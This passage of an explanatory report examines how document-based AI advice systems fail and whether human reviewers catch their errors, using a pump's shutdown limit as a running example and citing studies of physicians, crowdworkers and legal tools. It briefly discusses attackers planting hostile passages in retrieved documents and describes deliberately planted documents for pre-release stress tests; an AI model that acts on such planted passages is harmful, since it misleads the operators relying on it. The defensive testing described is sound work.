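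All four methods depend on bad passages being a minority. That assumption is reasonable when an attacker has inserted one web page among ten, but less so when a plant's staff have copied a withdrawn limit into several documents, because the current notice is then the outlier. Removing the minority can also hide a genuine disagreement. If seven passages repeat the manual's limit of 85 °C and one, the vendor bulletin, gives 80 °C, ReliabilityRAG would probably drop the bulletin, although an operator needs to see it. MADAM-RAG's debate is meant to keep several valid answers, and ARCagent's register makes the software present both sides. For advice about a safety limit, separate answers therefore seem better used to detect disagreement than to decide which limit the operator sees.

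### Rules that can overrule the model

A system can also withhold a conclusion after the model has written it. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the Condition Insight Agent, an IBM system that summarises the condition of industrial equipment. Ordinary software first turns repair records, meter readings and known types of failure into a structured summary. A language model then uses this summary to write an explanation and recommendations, and to label the equipment "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data".

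Separate software applies written rules to the same evidence, such as the number of overdue repairs or unusual meter readings, and assigns its own label. If this label differs from the model's, the model has probably misapplied the criteria. According to O'Donncha and colleagues, the system revised or suppressed unsupported conclusions before users saw them.

The system was run on about 1,500 pieces of equipment at 14 sites. Many received the label "Not Enough Data", which is reassuring because the system might otherwise have guessed. Practitioners estimated that reviewing one piece of equipment by hand takes 20 to 30 minutes, while the system produced its summary in 15 to 30 seconds. The system only gave advice, and practitioners sometimes overrode it because of local knowledge or planned changes.

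These case studies show that such a system can run on incomplete company data and report when it has too little. The researchers did not compare its assessments with faults that engineers later confirmed, so the studies do not establish whether the assessments were right. In a separate comparison of prompts, the model's label matched the rules for about 70% of the equipment with a plain prompt and about 90% with a prompt that included the criteria. These percentages measure how well the model followed the rules, which could themselves miss a failing bearing. The rule check was active with both prompts, so the comparison cannot show how many errors the check prevented.

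The rules also covered only the overall label. If software can work out the label by itself, the model mainly contributes the explanation, which can still contain unsupported sentences. An LLM judge rated fewer than 1% of statements as unsupported with either prompt.

For the pump, engineers could write a narrower rule that lets the system display a shutdown limit only if the same number appears in a document marked as in force for that pump model. This would block an invented 75 °C for hot liquid, as well as revision B's 95 °C. It would not catch a limit copied from the wrong row of the correct table. It also depends on someone keeping the "in force" marks up to date, and a missing mark would block a correct answer.

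### Where the user goes when the system declines

Withholding weak answers can greatly reduce errors. Liu and colleagues measured this by having CoRM-RAG decline the questions where its best passage had the lowest predicted score. The following results for every 100 biased questions are calculated from their percentages.

| Questions declined | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 47 |
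| 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 50 | 39 | 11 |

Of the first 20 answers withheld, about 17 would have been wrong. Withholding the next 30 helps less, because about 11 of them would have been right. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the system still scores slightly below zero at the last setting (0.39 − 4 × 0.11 = −0.05), so it would do better never to answer biased questions. This calculation assumes that declining does no harm, which is realistic only if the user has another way to get the answer.

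One alternative is the original document. The link to it should work without the search and open the complete, official manual instead of the passages the system stores. If page 41 is missing from the scan, the operator needs the manufacturer's file or the paper copy, and someone should check beforehand that it contains the page.

The other alternative is to refer the question to a qualified person, such as the engineer responsible for the pump. The system should pass on the question, the passages it found and the reason it declined, so that the engineer does not have to start again. The engineer would respond differently to "no passage gives a limit for hot liquid" than to "two documents in force give different limits". The plant also needs to decide in advance what the operator should do while waiting, such as following the lower of two conflicting limits.

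Engineers have to answer the questions a system declines, so their time limits how cautious the system can be. If operators ask 200 questions a day and the system declines 20%, engineers receive 40 referrals. At ten minutes each, these take nearly seven hours. A plant that cannot spare the time must either accept more wrong answers or improve the documents so that the system declines less often.

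### Breaking the system on purpose

Before release, a team can deliberately create each kind of document failure and see what the system does. The team starts with a question that the system should answer correctly from good documents, then introduces one failure and asks the question again.

| Change | Response that passes | Unaltered control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the page with the limit, and every copy of the limit | States that the documents do not give it | With the page in place, answers 85 °C |
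| Add the superseded revision B | Answers 85 °C and cites revision C | With revision C alone, answers 85 °C |
| Add the vendor bulletin | Gives both limits with their sources | With revision C alone, answers 85 °C and reports no conflict |
| Make the search return an error, an empty list or part of a table | Reports that the search failed or may be incomplete | With the search working, answers 85 °C |

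The controls detect systems that pass by refusing or doubting everything. A system that always declines to answer would pass the first and last tests but fail their controls. The superseded-document test needs an additional control, a question about 2021, for which revision B is the right source. Otherwise a system could pass by rejecting every old document.

A control also shows whether the change caused the failure. In the ContextNest test, the search that included archived versions led to two wrong answers out of 30, and the control, a search of current versions, led to three. Without the control, a reader might blame the archived versions for both errors in the first search, but one of them was a miss that occurred with both searches.

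The test with partial results is probably the hardest of these. If the system fails it, the search software may need fixing instead of the model. The search could return the total number of rows along with the results, so that ordinary software can count the rows that arrived and add a warning if any are missing.

The team should repeat both the altered run and its control, since results can vary even when nothing has changed. Kraishan found this with agents, and Sulpovar and colleagues found it with search. They tested a common kind of search by meaning, rebuilding its index several times and choosing fast but less thorough settings. When they ran each of 50 questions 20 times on a collection of 1,060 documents, this search returned different sets of documents for 40 of the questions. Keyword search returned the same documents every time. Saving the retrieved passages with each answer lets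 the team tell whether the search or the model caused a failure.

Planted documents should be as realistic as possible. A real old revision is a better test than a copy with one number changed, since detectors have scored much better on invented errors than on natural ones. Simple software can grade most answers about a numerical limit. It is harder to grade whether a response explains a conflict properly, and if an LLM judge does this, a person should check at least some of its verdicts.

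### What no failures in 100 tests can show

Suppose the system passes all 100 tests. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If it fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 3% and n = 100, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048. A system that fails 3% of the time would therefore pass all 100 tests about one time in 20. Statisticians usually take this one-in-20 chance as the cut-off, which gives a simple rule for a test without failures:

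highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a system passes n tests with no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. No failures in 100 tests still allows a failure rate of about 3%, which could mean 30 bad answers a day if the system handles 1,000 questions a day. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the system would have to pass about 3,000 tests in a row.

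The rule applies separately to each kind of failure. If the 100 tests consist of 25 for each row in the table and the system passes them all, the upper limit on its true failure rate for superseded documents is about 12%. The limit rises quickly if the system fails any tests. It is about 4.7% for one failure in 100 tests, and about 15% for ContextNest's one failure in 30.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the test questions are independent. A hundred versions of the question about bearing temperature are closer to one test than to 100, because they all depend on the same page and the same search and may pass or fail together. A better set includes different pumps, manuals and types of question in roughly the proportions that operators will ask about them. Even then, the test result holds only on average over all questions, as a conformal limit does.

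The old results may also no longer apply after a change to the model, the search or the collection, but repeating 3,000 tests after every update may be impractical. An agent that takes 107 seconds per question, like the one Esfandiarpoor and colleagues tested, would need about 89 hours to run them one after another, and the controls would double that. A team could instead run 100 new tests after a small update, but if it relies on those alone, the limit for the updated system goes back to about 3%.

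## Do the people who use the advice catch the remaining errors?

Whatever gets past the search, the model and the automatic checks reaches a person. In the pump example, an operator reads "shut down at 95 °C" next to an accurate quote from revision B, which revision C has replaced. To stop this error, the operator needs four things:

- a reason to doubt the answer;
- access to the source, and here also to the current manual;
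- time to look;
- enough knowledge to judge what the source contains.

The check fails if any of these is missing, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose the operator doubts half of the wrong answers, can reach the right document in 90% of those cases, has time to read it in 80% of those, and then judges it correctly 90% of the time. The operator catches 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 32% of the errors. Doubt is the least likely step in this invented example, and probably often in practice too, because a fluent answer with a real reference gives the operator little reason to doubt it.

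Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Both are behaviors, whereas trust is an attitude, a distinction that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) takes from human-factors research. For example, an operator may distrust the system but still follow its advice because an alarm is sounding. A study has to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance, because people who rejected every answer would never over-rely but would also reject the correct ones.

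### Reading the explanation or reading the passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared explanations with the passages behind them. They asked 80 crowdworkers to each judge 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some participants saw only the claim. The others also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation GPT-3.5 had written from those passages, both, or two opposing explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false.

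On average, passages and explanations improved accuracy about equally, from 59% with neither to 73% with passages and 74% with an explanation. Reading the explanation took 1.0 minute per claim, compared with 2.5 for the passages. But the results depended on whether GPT-3.5's single explanation gave the right verdict.

| What people saw | Accuracy, explanation right | Accuracy, explanation wrong |
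|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two opposing explanations | 73% | 56% |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. Adding the passages to the explanation didn't significantly improve their performance, although people who had both spent as long on each claim as those who had only the passages.

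GPT-3.5's explanations gave the right verdict 80.4% of the time when the ten retrieved passages contained all the evidence, compared with 67.6% when the search missed some of it. In every group that received help, people were also less accurate on the claims with missing evidence.

Opposing explanations reduced over-reliance, raising accuracy by 21 points when the single explanation was wrong, but they lowered it by 14 points when it was right. They therefore raise average accuracy only if the single explanation is wrong more than 14/35 = 40% of the time. GPT-3.5's explanations were wrong 22% of the time, and a newer model's would probably be wrong less often. Opposing explanations are easier to justify where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

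GPT-3.5 is long out of date and each group had only 16 people, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. When people without the passages recognized that an explanation was wrong, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. Stronger models that write more consistently would give people fewer such clues.

### Links that people do not open

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested links and explanations separately. In an online experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from an assistant that was wrong half the time. Participants could open the links, which led to real, mostly accurate pages.

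| Answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or links, people agreed with wrong answers more than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, so they increased reliance without making it more selective. Links alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

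Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. After a wrong answer, those who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Nearly two thirds of those who opened a link still ended up wrong, even though an accurate page was available. Participants chose whether to click, so the gap may partly reflect differences between people who check and people who don't.

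Visible inconsistencies also helped people catch errors. In one case the assistant answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Agreement with wrong answers was 69.7% when the explanation had such a contradiction and 83.3% when it did not. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations had one, and the researchers had not introduced them deliberately.

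People open sources far more readily when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims each. Every claim came with a true-or-false verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, the model's degree of certainty, and two evidence documents that opened in the same window. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or call for more research. Sixty-four percent of them opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

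Participants used 35.7% of the wrong verdicts and declined to use about 27% of the right ones. Reliance was about the same whether the system explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or gave no explanation. But explanations reduced how much participants read. 83% of participants who got no explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who got one.

Sun's (2026) thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes this experiment, distinguishes between whether an explanation reads as sensible, whether it helps the user decide, and whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. The experiment concerns the second. For a fact-checking task with short documents, easy access to the evidence mattered more to participants than the type of explanation. They also wanted to know the name of the source, which the researchers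 had deliberately left out. Some tried to guess the source's quality from the presence of statistics, which an unreliable source can also contain.

Crowd experiments on data analysis had a similar result. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people rated incorrect claims as less accurate when a citation opened the analysis steps in a floating window than when they saw program code or no explanation. Commercial products seem to give users less help with checking claims. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine chat systems and concluded that, in these designs, references often serve as decoration instead of as tools for checking.

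### What does "85% confident" mean to a reader?

A system can also state how sure it is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer carried a confidence label, a percentage, source icons or no indicator. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people found the chatbot, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured people's impressions of the chatbot rather than any decisions they made using its answers.

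Their interviews with eight users suggest one reason a confidence figure is hard to use. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was correct or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to do it again. Operators who assume this will check less because they see a high confidence figure.

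*PaperTrail* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which stronger warnings, such as marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer, made people follow wrong advice less often. These measures often took people more time and did not reliably make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

### Physicians given wrong advice

Unlike crowdworkers answering trivia, physicians have the knowledge that the fourth condition requires, and several trials have tested how they respond to bad advice.

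*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ordinary diagnostic references and advice from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

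Physicians given flawed advice scored 14.0 percentage points lower after adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7), averaged across all six cases. If the planted errors did not lower scores in the three cases without them, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. Neither the training nor the references prevented the loss.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a later trial, tested whether information about a model's accuracy would make physicians more cautious about its advice. The trial offered 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with errors planted in three. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average judgment of three models from different families. This group scored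 7.6 points higher than physicians who did not see the accuracy information (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The result is encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers had put the errors into one model's advice, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to make the same errors. Kohli's panel of nine showed that models from different families share many naturally occurring errors, and three raters reading the same superseded guideline could all show green for outdated advice.

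Whether people catch errors also depends on the form of the advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, which was sometimes wrong. A step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no help. Neither a diagnosis alone nor a ranked list of five possible diagnoses made a significant difference. When the top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists given the ranked list followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for those given the step-by-step explanation.

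Explanations therefore seem to mislead crowdworkers but help radiologists resist errors, most likely because radiologists know enough to check each step against the image. But the step-by-step output was also right more often (80% of cases, against 65% for the top of the ranked list). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step format no longer gave a significant advantage. The radiologists had no cited sources to open.

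Expertise protects only partly against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

### A citation that seems to support the answer

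*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to document-based advice. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they recorded their own answer, then saw the answer of a retrieval system running on Llama-4 Scout and the passages it cited, with the relevant sentences highlighted. They judged whether each passage supported the system's answer and could change their own.

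The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. There was no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from the physicians reconsidering their answers.

What they did when they disagreed with the system depended heavily on the citations:

| Physician's own answer and the system's | At least one passage seemed supportive | None seemed supportive |
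|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: took the system's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Reading the passages worked very well as a check when they looked irrelevant, but mostly failed when one looked supportive. The 8 of 23 result comes from a small sample, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not randomly assign how supportive the passages were. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the system's answer, so some may have called a passage supportive because the answer had already convinced them.

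A common recommendation for reducing over-reliance is to record one's own answer before seeing the advice, because this forces people to think first. These physicians did so on every question and still deferred to the advice in 15 of those 23 cases.

Chanda and colleagues attribute the harm to passages that were on topic but did not establish the answer. A superseded document is a harder case, because revision B does support 95 °C. Readers could detect the error only from the document's edition and status, and the study hid the names of the sources so that physicians would judge only the text. None of these experiments tested whether people notice that a genuine source is out of date.

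### Good advice that physicians leave out

Under-reliance gets less attention but can do as much harm. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 US generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for six real consultation cases each, some with a GPT-5.4 chat and some without AI. The physicians could question the model but exchanged fewer than two messages per case on average. AI help improved their plans, but they often left out valuable recommendations the model had made and scored below many AI systems working alone.

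In the same work's tests of AI systems without physicians, more than 80% of potentially severe errors were omissions, such as not mentioning a necessary test. Omissions are the hardest errors for a reviewer to catch, because the physician has no statement or citation to check and must think of the missing test independently.

Results like these suggest that adding a person may not always make the outcome safer. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which physicians working with a language model did not automatically do better than the model alone. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were also no more accurate than their system alone. All of this evidence comes from written cases in which the model had the same information as the physician, whereas in a clinic the physician can also examine the patient.

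### How many errors reach a lawyer?

The best-known evidence on commercial legal tools is the Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025. Vendors had advertised "hallucination-free" citations. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) dates the tests to May 2024 and gives hallucination rates by product. Among the commercial tools, Lexis+ AI had the lowest rate (17%) and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research the highest (33%). GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated 43% of the time.

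If errors are independent, a lawyer who asks ten such questions has an 84% chance of receiving at least one hallucination at the lower of the two commercial rates (1 − 0.83¹⁰) and a 98% chance at the higher. The questions were meant to reveal weaknesses, so everyday rates may have been lower. The study did not measure how many of these errors lawyers caught, so it cannot show how many would have ended up in a court filing.

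The rates are more than two years old. Another LLRX commentary, *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), advises caution because the study seems to have tested older versions of the products. The rates are therefore poor estimates for the tools of December 2026, but they are still good evidence that a vendor's assurance does not replace checking. Magesh and colleagues present them as relevant to lawyers' duty to supervise and verify AI output.

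### Is a human in the loop enough?

The case for relying on human review is stronger than the failures alone suggest. In the fact-checking study, people used right verdicts twice as often as wrong ones, and the dermatology physicians changed far more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Professionals also do not always defer to the advice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, software could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, so there was no sign that physicians were copying its text. However, the trial did not plant errors, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have caught them. Human reviewers can also be held responsible, and they can know things the system does not, such as that a pump had new bearings last week.

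The opposing view is that assigning a person to review every answer does not ensure review, because the interface and the workload determine whether it happens. Most of the experiments support this view. Users left most links on another page unopened, but not documents in the same window. Physicians who had a warning light scored higher than physicians who had the same advice without one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify, which is a problem because people often seek advice on hard questions.

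Time may be the strictest limit on checking. If operators at the plant ask 200 questions a day, and checking an answer takes as long as judging a claim did in Si and colleagues' experiment, reading the passages for every answer would take about 8.4 hours of staff time a day. Reading only the explanations would take about 3.4 hours. A busy plant will tend to read only the explanations, which is the kind of review that did worst when the explanation was wrong.

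A plant can make operators more likely to catch errors by showing the full page with its edition and status beside the answer, by sending doubtful answers to someone with time to check them, and by not asking operators to confirm every trivial answer. It can also measure how many errors they catch. Chanda and colleagues recommend reporting separately how people do when they disagree with the system and the system is wrong. For the pump, that means putting some wrong answers into a training exercise, including one that quotes revision B word for word, and counting how many the operators stop.
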